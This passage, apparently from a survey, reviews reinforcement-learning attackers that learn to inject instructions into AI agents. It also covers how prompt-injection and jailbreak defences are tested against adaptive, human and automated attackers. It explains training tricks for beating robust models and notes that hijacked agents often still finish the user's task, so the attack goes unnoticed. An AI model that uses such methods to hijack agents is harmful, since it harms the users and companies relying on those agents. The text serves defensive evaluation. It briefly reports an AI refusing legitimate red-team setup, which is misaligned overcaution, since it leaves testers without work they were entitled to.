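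Chen and colleagues give this as the reason jailbreak methods adapt badly to injection. In their comparison on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a plain injected instruction succeeded 11.2% of the time. GCG raised the rate to only 23.0%, even with the model's gradients, while TAP reached 36.6%.

Search methods do much worse against models with better defences. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks on GPT-5 nano using InjecAgent, a simple benchmark in which the agent makes a single decision. The search methods PAIR and TAP succeeded 1% and 8% of the time. Two attackers trained by trial and error reached 86% and 95%, but such training works only if some trials succeed.

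### Rewards within a group

Training a model by reward in this way is called reinforcement learning. Here the attacker is the model being trained, and each text it plants gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training changes the attacker's weights, so what it learns on one case carries over to others.

Most of the attackers described here compare rewards within a group of attempts at the same case, by a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It turns each reward into a number called the advantage:

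$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, $\bar r$ is the group's average and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all rewards are equal, every advantage counts as zero.

Suppose the attacker writes four texts to get the Paris hotel booked.

| Rewards | Average | Advantages |
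|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00 |

The attacker learns nothing when all four attempts fail or all four succeed. When one succeeds and three fail, training pushes the attacker strongly towards the text that worked. In the last row, all four attempts failed, but the attacker has a graded score for them, so the best failure gets almost as large an advantage as the single success did.

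Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so rewards of 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 would produce the same advantages as the last row. Small differences between failures therefore affect training as much as large ones, even when they come from noise or bias in the score.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) showed that plain GRPO does badly when success is rare. The attacker's success rate reached about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model without special defences, but stayed near zero against commercial models and models trained to resist injection, even after long training. Training on Llama first and then switching to GPT-4o did not help, because the attacker still earned almost no reward after the switch.

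### An easier target alongside the hard one

Their solution, RL-Hammer, trains the attacker on both targets at once. Each text goes to a hard target and an easy one, and the reward is a weighted average of the two results:

$$r=\alpha\,s_{\text{hard}}+(1-\alpha)\,s_{\text{easy}}$$

where each $s$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. While the hard target resists everything, the easy one still separates the attempts. A text that happens to work on both earns more than a text that works only on the easy target, so the attacker has a reason to prefer it. Wen and colleagues had noticed that an attacker training on an easy model occasionally found such texts partway through. Further training then fitted it too closely to the easy model.

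On InjecAgent, an attacker trained only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a 0% success rate against GPT-4o, while one trained on both models reached 98%. The highest success rate against GPT-5 was 72%, from an attacker trained on GPT-5 mini as well as GPT-5. An attacker trained on GPT-5 mini but not GPT-5 had a 92% success rate against GPT-5 mini and 0% against GPT-5.

These rates come from a setting that favours the attacker. The agent in InjecAgent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to call. AgentDojo gives the agent every tool in the environment. There, the same method reached 51% on GPT-4o, and its rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83% to 26%. The best handwritten template reached 21% on GPT-4o and 12% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

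Wen and colleagues also saw a small case of a proxy score diverging from the goal. They wanted the attacker to write in a fixed format because its texts sometimes ran on endlessly. When they rewarded the format separately, the attacker soon mastered it but did poorly at the attack, even though the extra reward was small. They then gave the reward only when the attack succeeded and the format was right.

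### Making more of rare successes

PISmith keeps a single target and changes how the attacker learns from it. Yin, Geng and colleagues identified two problems with plain GRPO. First, the attacker copies its first few successes, so its texts grow more alike and it stops discovering anything new. Training then stalls before the attacker has found an approach that works widely. Second, even an attacker that keeps varying its texts learns slowly, because its few successes are heavily outnumbered by failures, which show only what did not work.

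To address the first problem, PISmith adds a reward bonus for entropy, which measures how evenly the attacker spreads probability over the possible next tokens. An attacker with low entropy writes nearly the same text every time. The bonus is largest when successes are rarest, and it stops once the texts are varied enough, because an unlimited bonus would lead the attacker to write random words.

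To address the second problem, PISmith multiplies each successful attempt's advantage by a factor $\gamma(\bar r)$ that grows as the average reward falls and returns to 1 when successes are common. In the four-attempt example with one success, a factor of 2 would raise the successful attempt's advantage from 1.73 to 3.46 and leave the failures at −0.58.

They tested each part on Meta-SecAlign-8B, an open model that its developers had trained to ignore injected instructions. The figures are averages over 13 sets of tasks, such as answering questions about a document.

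| Version | Success rate of a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| With extra weight for successes only | 9% |
| With the entropy bonus only | 57% |
| With both | 87% |

The extra weight on successes had almost no effect by itself, because the attacker found so few of them. Once the entropy bonus produced more successes, the weight added another 30 percentage points.

RL-Hammer scored 48% on the same tasks. GPT-4o mini judged whether each attack had succeeded, so its errors could account for part of PISmith's lead. The lead was also smaller on InjecAgent, where PISmith scored 99% to RL-Hammer's 98% against the same defended model, and 95% to 86% against GPT-5 nano.

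The range of training cases also matters. After training on one of AgentDojo's four environments, PISmith succeeded on 24% of single attempts against GPT-5 nano across the whole benchmark. Adding cases from AgentDyn to the training, with the same method and all-or-nothing reward, raised this to 52%.

### Comparing with the best attempt so far

AutoInject, the method of Chen and colleagues, gives failed attempts different rewards by having a second model compare them. The attacker keeps the best text it has found so far, $x^*$. The comparison model reads the attacker's goal, the user's task, the new text $x$ and $x^*$, and predicts which text is likelier to work. Its confidence in the new text becomes part of the reward:

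$$R=w_1\,r_{\text{attack}}+w_2\,r_{\text{user}}+w_3\,P(x\succ x^*)$$

Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ is 1 if the agent took the attacker's action, $r_{\text{user}}$ is 1 if it also finished the user's task, and $P(x\succ x^*)$ is the comparison model's probability that $x$ is better than $x^*$. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set the importance of each term. Chen and colleagues adjust the comparison's weight during training so that it guides the attacker early on without outweighing real successes later.

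Zhang and colleagues asked the target to compare inputs, whereas the comparison model in these experiments, GPT-4o mini, compares the two texts without seeing how the target responded to either. A comparison therefore requires no query to the target, but it also provides no direct evidence about it. The score reflects GPT-4o mini's prediction of what works on agents in general. If the target has different weaknesses, the attacker is following a misleading signal.

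On AgentDojo, AutoInject succeeded in 58.00% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.60% for the best handwritten template. The figures against GPT-5 nano were 11.49% and 1.60%. These comparisons gave AutoInject an advantage because it could try up to 260 texts per case, while a template is one fixed text.

A fairer comparison is with an evolutionary search that has the same query limit, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the best texts. On two small open models, the search did about as well as AutoInject, scoring 40.0% to AutoInject's 42.5% on one and 35.0% for both on the other. Training the attacker helped mainly against the harder target, GPT-5 nano, where AutoInject reached 36.57% in AgentDojo's banking environment and the evolutionary search reached 13.9%.

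Chen and colleagues also removed the comparisons and the training in turn, again in the banking environment.

| Version | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.69% | 36.57% |
| Without comparisons | 95.14% | 25.00% |
| Without training the attacker | 88.32% | 19.44% |
| Without either | 90.51% | 17.36% |

Attacks on GPT-4.1 nano succeeded so often that the attacker could learn from success and failure alone. On GPT-5 nano, adding comparisons gave training a useful signal and raised the trained attacker's success rate by nearly 12 percentage points. Using comparisons only to pick the best of a fixed attacker's attempts raised its success rate by about 2 points.

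The reward for finishing the user's task also complicates the version without comparisons. Two failed attacks can earn different rewards if only one disturbed the user's work. Training then favours the one that disturbed less, so the group provides a training signal, but not about how to make the attack succeed. The reward did have its intended effect. GPT-5 nano finished 90.20% of user tasks under attack, against 80.41% without an attack, so a user with a hijacked agent would often have seen no failed task to make them suspicious.

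### A judge's score in a conversation

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, hid nothing in the agent's data. Their attacker, Slingshot, is a model without tools that holds a conversation with an agent and tries to get it to use its own tools in ways it would normally refuse. A program checks whether the forbidden tool call took place. Slingshot's reward is

$$R=(R_{\text{success}}+R_{\text{judge}})\times P$$

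where $R_{\text{success}}$ is 1 or 0 and $R_{\text{judge}}$ is a judge model's score from 0 to 1 for how coherent the attacker's strategy was, whatever came of it. The factor $P$ combines penalties for refusals, for gibberish and for conversations that the agent broke off. Before penalties, a failure can earn at most 1 and a success earns at least 1, so the judge cannot rank a well-argued failure above a clumsy success.

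Slingshot succeeded on 67.0% of attempts at 41 difficult tasks that it had not trained on. The same model, given written instructions on how to attack instead of training, succeeded on 1.7%. When Nellessen and Kachman removed the judge's score from the reward, Slingshot's success rate fell to 58.5%. They kept the penalties, but these multiply the reward, so every failed attempt earned zero without the judge's score. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on success and failure alone.

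However, success was not very rare in this training, because Nellessen and Kachman chose tasks on which the untrained attacker already succeeded 6% to 20% of the time. By the formula for informative groups, 46% to 89% of groups of ten would be informative at those rates. Nellessen and Kachman also followed Wen and colleagues in training against two versions of the agent, one without extra instructions to watch for security problems. A judge's score might matter more when the untrained attacker almost never succeeds.

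The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the run with the judge's score allowed up to three messages per conversation during training and the run without it allowed one. Nellessen and Kachman argue that this makes no difference, because the two formats peaked at similar levels in a separate comparison, 77.4% and 73.1%. But that gap of about 4 points is half the effect they attribute to the judge.

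Slingshot was trained against one target, and its attacks transferred to only some other models. Without further training, it succeeded on 57.8% of attempts against DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 26.1% and 40.7% for plain requests from the untrained model. Against GPT-5 nano and Claude 3 Haiku, it succeeded on 0.3% and 0.0% of attempts, slightly worse than the untrained model.

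### Ordering the targets by difficulty

None of these changes guarantees a first success. PISmith's multiplier has no effect when the advantage is zero. AutoInject and Slingshot can rank failures, but only by using another model to assess them. Yin, Jin and colleagues call the resulting deadlock the cold-start problem in *Climbing the Hill*. They trained PISmith and RL-Hammer against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra on AgentDyn, and neither produced a successful attack in the evaluation, even with ten attempts per case.

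They then trained one attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust targets, an approach called curriculum learning. Only the target changed between stages, while the attack goals, the training cases and the method, PISmith, stayed the same. They chose targets that the attacker could already beat occasionally, so that some groups would be informative from the start. To check this, they froze the attacker after each stage and counted its successes against the next candidate, which takes much less compute than a full round of training.

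| Targets in training, in order | Tested on | One attempt | Ten attempts (ASR@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

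The sequence that began with GPT-4o mini ended at 1.4%, and the one that began with GPT-5 nano ended at 87.5%. Both had the same number of stages, so extra training does not explain the difference. Yin, Jin and colleagues compared what the attackers wrote for one case. The attacker trained on GPT-4o mini openly contradicted the user's request, which works on a weak model but is what developers train robust models to reject. GPT-5 nano was resistant enough that the attacker trained on it learned a different approach. If that single example is typical, a useful intermediate target needs to be easier to beat than the final target but have some of the same defences.

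This could also explain why RL-Hammer failed here. Its easy target was an undefended Llama model, which may have taught it the same bad habit. The explanation also fits Wen and colleagues' best result against GPT-5, which came with GPT-5 mini as an additional target. Yin, Jin and colleagues did not try RL-Hammer with a better-chosen easy target. The effect of this choice is also hard to separate from other causes. *Heads of Security* (2026), which trained RL-Hammer attackers with different easy targets, cautions that differences between its results do not reflect training effort alone.

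A training stage could start with very few successes. Before the Terra stage, Yin, Jin and colleagues tested the attacker ten times on each of 180 training cases. An attacker trained only against GPT-5 nano failed all 1,800 times. One trained against GPT-5 nano and Luna succeeded on 1.9% of attempts. Those successes came from 11 cases (6.1%), on which roughly one attempt in three worked. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 17% of cases would have had at least one success.

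Although its successes had been concentrated in just 11 cases, the attacker learned to succeed on others too. After the Terra stage, its ASR@10 was 58.3% on the training cases, and 45.0% and 31.7% on AgentDyn's other two domains, where it had not trained. On AgentDojo, a different benchmark, it was 29.9%.

The finished attacker also worked on models it had not been trained against, with an ASR@10 of 47.3% against the newer GPT-6-Luna and between 21.8% and 95.4% against five others. Before training, it had scored zero on all of them except Muse-Spark-1.2, where it reached 0.2%. Another round of training against Muse-Spark-1.2 raised its ASR@10 on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%, and it then reached 73.9% on the next version, Muse-Spark-1.3. An attacker that already succeeds sometimes can therefore be trained further against a new target without a new sequence.

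GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in that family, had a lower ASR@10 of 7.3%. On the training domain the rate was 16.7%, higher than the 6.1% at which the Terra stage started. By Yin, Jin and colleagues' rule, it should be possible to train an attacker against Sol, but they lacked the query budget to test this.

In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) found that the trained attacker had the highest success rate, at equal cost, of the attackers they ran against Qwen3.6-35B on AgentDojo. A version of their own method came second. It does no training and has a language model rewrite failed texts using a judge's comments. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the hardest target they tested, AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than those of the recent attackers they compared it with. Attackers can therefore deal with sparse rewards without training in advance, and a judge's written comments can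 give them more information than a number.

### When an attack ends at zero

When an attack never succeeds, the target may be robust, or the attacker may have failed to find its first success. Luna and Terra would have seemed immune if the experiment had stopped after direct training. Yin, Jin and colleagues note that 1,800 failures do not prove a success rate of exactly zero. If the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.17%, or one success in 600.

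*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports a much smaller test, with no successes in 50 attempts on each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It describes the attack as a reinforcement-learning baseline, but the attack was the random search that Chen and colleagues had used for comparison, with five queries per case and no trained attacker. Fifty failures cannot rule out a 5% success rate on either model, and five queries give an attacker almost no opportunity to learn.

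A low attack success rate is more convincing when the same kind of training works well elsewhere. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. On one benchmark, trained attacks raised the success rate against undefended GPT-5.4 mini from 40.8% to 86.7%. An attacker trained directly against the image defence reached only 1.0%. The training method evidently worked on the undefended model, so the defence had blocked either the attacks or the feedback needed to learn them. Training an attacker on a weaker version of the defence first might show which it was.

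The amount of training also affects rankings. *AutoDojo* first gave each attacker the same number of runs against the target, then repeated the test with the longer training that RL-Hammer's and PISmith's developers had used. Both attackers improved against nearly every defence, PISmith substantially, but AutoDojo's method remained the strongest against eight of the defences.

### Signals outside the test environment

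All of these attackers trained in benchmarks that supply feedback after every attempt. Someone who plants text for another person's agent to find would get much less feedback.

| Signal | In a test environment | Against someone else's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the attacker's action happened | Always | Only if it has a visible effect, such as an email arriving |
| Whether the user's task also succeeded | Yes | No |
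| The agent's replies and tool calls | Usually | Replies only, and only if the attacker is in the conversation |
| How an easier model responds | Yes | Only in a copy of the agent's surroundings |
| Another model's comparison of two texts | Yes | Yes, but the attacker has to guess the user's task |

The comparison in AutoInject carries over best to attacks on deployed agents, because the attacker can run it on their own hardware. But it gives little information about the target, and the attacker would lack the success signal that corrects it. Chen and colleagues accept that an outsider cannot normally see whether the user's task succeeded. They also object that RL-Hammer needs an easier-to-attack model inside the target's environment, which an attacker can rarely arrange. Slingshot is better placed to get feedback, since it takes part in the conversation and can read the agent's replies.

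Outsiders also get far fewer attempts. The check before the Terra stage took 1,800 attempts on its own, whereas an outsider's planted text is tested only when an agent happens to read it. Damianakis and Psounis point out that a real attacker seldom knows how the target is set up and risks being caught with every failure. They tell their own attacker the user's task and the result of each attempt, and say that their success rates do not estimate the risk from real attackers.

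An outsider would realistically have to train the attacker on a copy of the agent and hope that the result transfers. Anyone can build a test agent around a commercial model by paying for queries, and Yin, Jin and colleagues used the models' public interfaces for their experiments. Training the attacker can also take little compute. Nellessen and Kachman needed about 39 hours on four graphics processors. Everything around the model, such as the company's instructions, tools and filters, is harder to copy.

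Published tests of transfer cover new models better than new surroundings. *Climbing the Hill* tested its attacker on new models and a new benchmark, but each time the attacker was given the user's task and a description of where its text would appear, so it could write a new text to fit. Chen and colleagues tested the more realistic case, in which the text is fixed in advance. They prepared texts on GPT-5 nano and reused them on other models for one attack goal across 16 banking tasks. The texts worked 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o mini, but no more than 7.9% of the time on GPT-4.1 nano and two Gemini models. In a second test, with eight pairs of tasks from all four AgentDojo environments, success ranged from 10.0% to 55.8% across models.

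A company testing its own agent has none of these problems, because its red team can see every signal in the table, run thousands of attempts and train attackers against easier versions of the agent. OpenAI has trained an internal attacker, GPT-Red, this way, by having it play against the models it is meant to test.

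## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt

The simplest way to test a defence is to replay a fixed list of known attacks and count how many still work. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but it leaves out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker uses feedback from earlier attempts to adjust the attack to the defence.

Suppose a fault lets 1,000 wrong combinations open the six-dial lock. Burglars have published 100 of them, and the maker blocks those. The lock now passes a test that uses the published list, but 900 other wrong combinations still open it. A burglar who tries small changes to the blocked combinations may soon find one that works.

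Published tests of language-model defences have often used attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences that had been evaluated this way. The developers had used fixed lists of attacks or general-purpose attacks with small budgets, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Twelve defences retested

Three of the defences add instructions to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Three others train the model on examples of attacks, and four are filters that inspect its inputs or outputs. The remaining two rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. One asks a model to repeat a secret phrase while it reads incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to do so.

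Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with the methods they thought most likely to work, choosing from gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, search, and human attackers. In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries per case. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10 so that failures could be ranked, and Gemini also received the target's replies. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning had five tries in each of 32 sessions per case. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

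The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the search, which covered 80 AgentDojo cases. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. The other four defences are filters.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 mini, search |
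|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 mini, the fixed attack never worked even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would have seemed perfect. Against the search, some defences helped a little and others did not help at all. PIGuard was the most resistant on Gemini, but with it the agent finished only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Some of its resistance may therefore come from blocking text that the agent needed.

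Training against known attacks did no better. Against a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, the fixed attack succeeded 5% of the time and the search succeeded 96% of the time. Trained attackers also jailbroke a model that uses circuit breakers, succeeding on every request.

Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their test cases, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. These defences suit fewer tasks, but the experiment is not evidence that they share the weakness of the defences it tested.

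Newer defences show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes agents that researchers trained with a system called PIPETTE. Off-the-shelf injections succeeded against two small models on less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of a separate set of 40 cases. Simple attacks had already broken all 40 on an unprotected model, so these cases were harder to defend, and only part of the difference comes from adaptation.

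### Access and effort

A developer could object that real attackers rarely have this much help. The search received the filters' confidence scores, which users don't normally see. The trained attackers used the target's token probabilities and started from a proprietary model without safety training. Nasr and colleagues also assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computation that would take.

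The evidence on effort mostly supports their conclusion. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 110 queries to reach their first success, depending on the model and defence. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, a number anyone with an ordinary account could send. The human attackers didn't know whether there was a defence, or which one, but they could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

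The objection about access is stronger. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and in 95% when the attacker had a full description of it, so most of the success didn't depend on that description. The filter results include no such comparison, so they don't show how much the confidence scores helped.

These results are therefore strong evidence that a determined attacker with a test copy can break the defences, but much weaker evidence about how often planted text would work on someone else's agent, where the attacker gets far less feedback. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because a design is hard to keep secret. A developer who wants to count limited access as protection can test whether it helps by running the same attack with and without each feedback signal.

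### What a test report should state

A success rate means little without the test conditions. Six of these conditions can change the result substantially, as the examples in the table show. The last example is hypothetical.

| What to state | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| The attacker's access | A description of MELON raised the search's success rate from 76% to 95% |
| The signal that guided the attack | Comparing failed attempts raised AutoInject's success rate on GPT-5 nano from 25% to 37% |
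| The query budget | Doubling the spending limit raised Hayase and colleagues' success rate on GPT-3.5 from 79.6% to 86.0% |
| The number of attempts that count | The best attacker in *Climbing the Hill* broke GPT-5.6-Terra on 18.3% of single attempts, and on 45.0% of cases when it had ten |
| How the testers verified success | People accepted only 22% of the successes that StrongREJECT reported in *A Coin Flip for Safety* |
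| Whether the provider could ban accounts | With a 1% risk of a ban after each query, an attacker would finish a 13-query search 88% of the time and a 200-query search 13% of the time |

The query budget covers everything the attacker sends while developing an attack. The number of attempts is how many finished attacks the testers score for each case. An attacker may use 800 queries to write one text and then have only one attempt with it, so a report that gives only one of these numbers can be misleading.

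An attack's reported success rate also depends on the denominator. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which people tried 271,588 injections, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded with 8,648. That is 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions.

For a chatbot, a report also has to state whether the attacker could continue the conversation after a refusal. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the success rate in longer conversations rose from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% on Claude Opus 4.6, but fell from 64.9% to 30.9% on Amazon's Nova Micro. The ranking of models on single messages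 therefore doesn't predict their ranking in conversation. Cisco wants developers to publish the conversational rate with every release, broken down by type of attack.

### Ten attempts and a thousand attempts

The number of attempts matters in a way that a single average can hide. If each attempt on GPT-5.6-Terra had independently succeeded 18.3% of the time, ten attempts would have broken

$$1-(1-0.183)^{10}\approx 0.87$$

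or 87% of cases. The measured figure was 45.0%, so the weakness must be concentrated in certain cases. If the 18.3% is an average over the same ten attempts, about 41% of attempts succeeded in the cases that broke, and none did in the rest.

These two figures aren't enough to predict the success rate with more attempts. If each attempt succeeds about 40% of the time in 45% of cases and never in the others, 100 attempts would break hardly any more cases than 10. But if the chance of success varies smoothly between cases, and is very low but not zero in many of them, a beta distribution fitted to the same two figures predicts that 100 attempts would break about two-thirds of cases. Testers can narrow the range of plausible predictions by publishing the number of successes in each case, or the success rate after several numbers of attempts.

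Very low failure rates need similar care. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) gives a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol on one set of attacks. Over 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-0.0005)^{1000}\approx 0.39$$

or 39%, and over 10,000 attempts it is more than 99%. An automated attacker can easily make that many if nobody stops it.

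The calculation also changes if failures are concentrated in a few cases. An overall rate of 0.05% could mean that 1% of cases fail 5% of the time and the rest never fail. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts on one randomly chosen case would then succeed only about 1% of the time, because the case would probably be a safe one. An attacker who made one attempt on each of 1,000 randomly chosen cases would still have a 39% chance of at least one success. A low average rate may therefore protect a particular user much better than it protects a provider with millions of users. Both calculations assume that the attacker learns nothing between attempts, but an adaptive attacker's later attempts should be better than the earlier ones.

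### Human testers

Anthropic has published two long human tests of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that read a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic reasons that someone without expertise would need correct answers to many questions to do serious harm.

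In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) first offered up to $15,000 to invited testers who could get a guarded model to answer ten questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in two months. The team estimated from usage logs that testers spent 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). One attempt at first appeared to have succeeded, but the cause was a fault in the software around the classifiers. Human testers try the whole system, including components that its designers may not have considered part of the defence.

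In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week, this time challenging people to get it to answer eight questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one with a universal jailbreak. Another's method was borderline universal, because it needed parts of one answer as input and had to be changed for some of the other questions.

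Anthropic says the public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also did not update the classifiers during the week or act against users who repeatedly triggered them, as it could in normal use. The test therefore shows that people with good feedback and no risk of a ban could beat the filters, but not how long the same people would have lasted on the ordinary service.

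The software developer Simon Willison objected to counting only universal jailbreaks, since a method that works on some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The earlier test supports his point. Its participants extracted some harmful information, and the best result under the strictest grading was six answers out of ten, but a count of universal jailbreaks alone would be zero.

Zero can also mean that the test was too short. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on a later version of the system, describes more than 1,700 hours of testing in which no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at the earlier rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,700 hours would be

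$$e^{-1700/3700}\approx 0.63$$

The later system may well be stronger, but this result alone is weak evidence for it. (One success is also a poor basis for estimating a rate.)

### The Gray Swan contests

The company Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack many models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Automated judges first decided whether an attempt had succeeded, and human experts from the UK AI Security Institute heard appeals. The organisers then replayed a selection of the successful attacks. These produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours with one query per behaviour, depending on the model, and nearly all of them with ten queries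 on most models.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a contest that tested only injections, on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a judge model checked that its final reply gave the user no sign of the attack. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew the exact tool call they had to cause, which Dziemian and colleagues call more permissive than real conditions. The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout, so there was no sign that participants were running out of successful attacks.

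Success rates from contests are a poor way to compare defences, because participants choose where to spend their effort. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash and 23.8% against the same model with PromptGuard. A filter that only blocks text should not make a model easier to attack, so the difference probably arose because different people attacked the two versions, or the same people had more practice by the time they attacked the second.

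Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a new injection contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection AI, 2026), the targets are production agent harnesses, the software that companies put around a model to make it an agent. This should bring the tests closer to real products than the simulated tools of earlier contests did. The platform bars participants who ignore a misbehaving AI agent, but this rule is meant to prevent accidents, not to imitate a provider that bans attackers.

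Attacking agents also takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack agents, although the community around the contests has not shrunk. Gray Swan (2026) put that community at more than 23,000 people in December. A falling success rate could therefore reflect a shortage of skilled attackers as well as stronger models.

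### Automated testers

In October 2025, human attackers still had the advantage. Nasr and colleagues compared the participants in their contest with their search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

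Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that its trained attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios on a copy of the Dziemian contest, compared with 13% for human testers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*). OpenAI ran this comparison itself and keeps GPT-Red private, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

Setting up a test can also be automated. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent they built for the security firm Dreadnode. An operator only has to describe the goal in plain language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, runs them and writes up the findings. In their example, the agent tested Meta's Llama Scout on 68 harmful goals and reported a success rate of about 85%. It ran 674 attacks in roughly three hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how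 LLMs get tested*.

This is good evidence of speed, but weak evidence of how well the agent would test a stronger defence. Llama Scout is a mid-sized open model from April 2025. Kimi 2.5 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, so judging errors may have inflated the success rate. Dheekonda and colleagues did not compare the agent with human experts, and Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at unfamiliar targets and long chains of reasoning. The agent's underlying model also sometimes refuses to set up a legitimate test because of its safety training. A full assessment would take days, and someone would still have to decide which findings are real.

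Automated attackers also have to keep changing. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks collected in Gray Swan's injection contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Those attacks were adaptive when people wrote them, but they became a fixed list once testers replayed them on new models. The one openly available adaptive attacker that Kurakin and colleagues could run also did poorly, even on older models.

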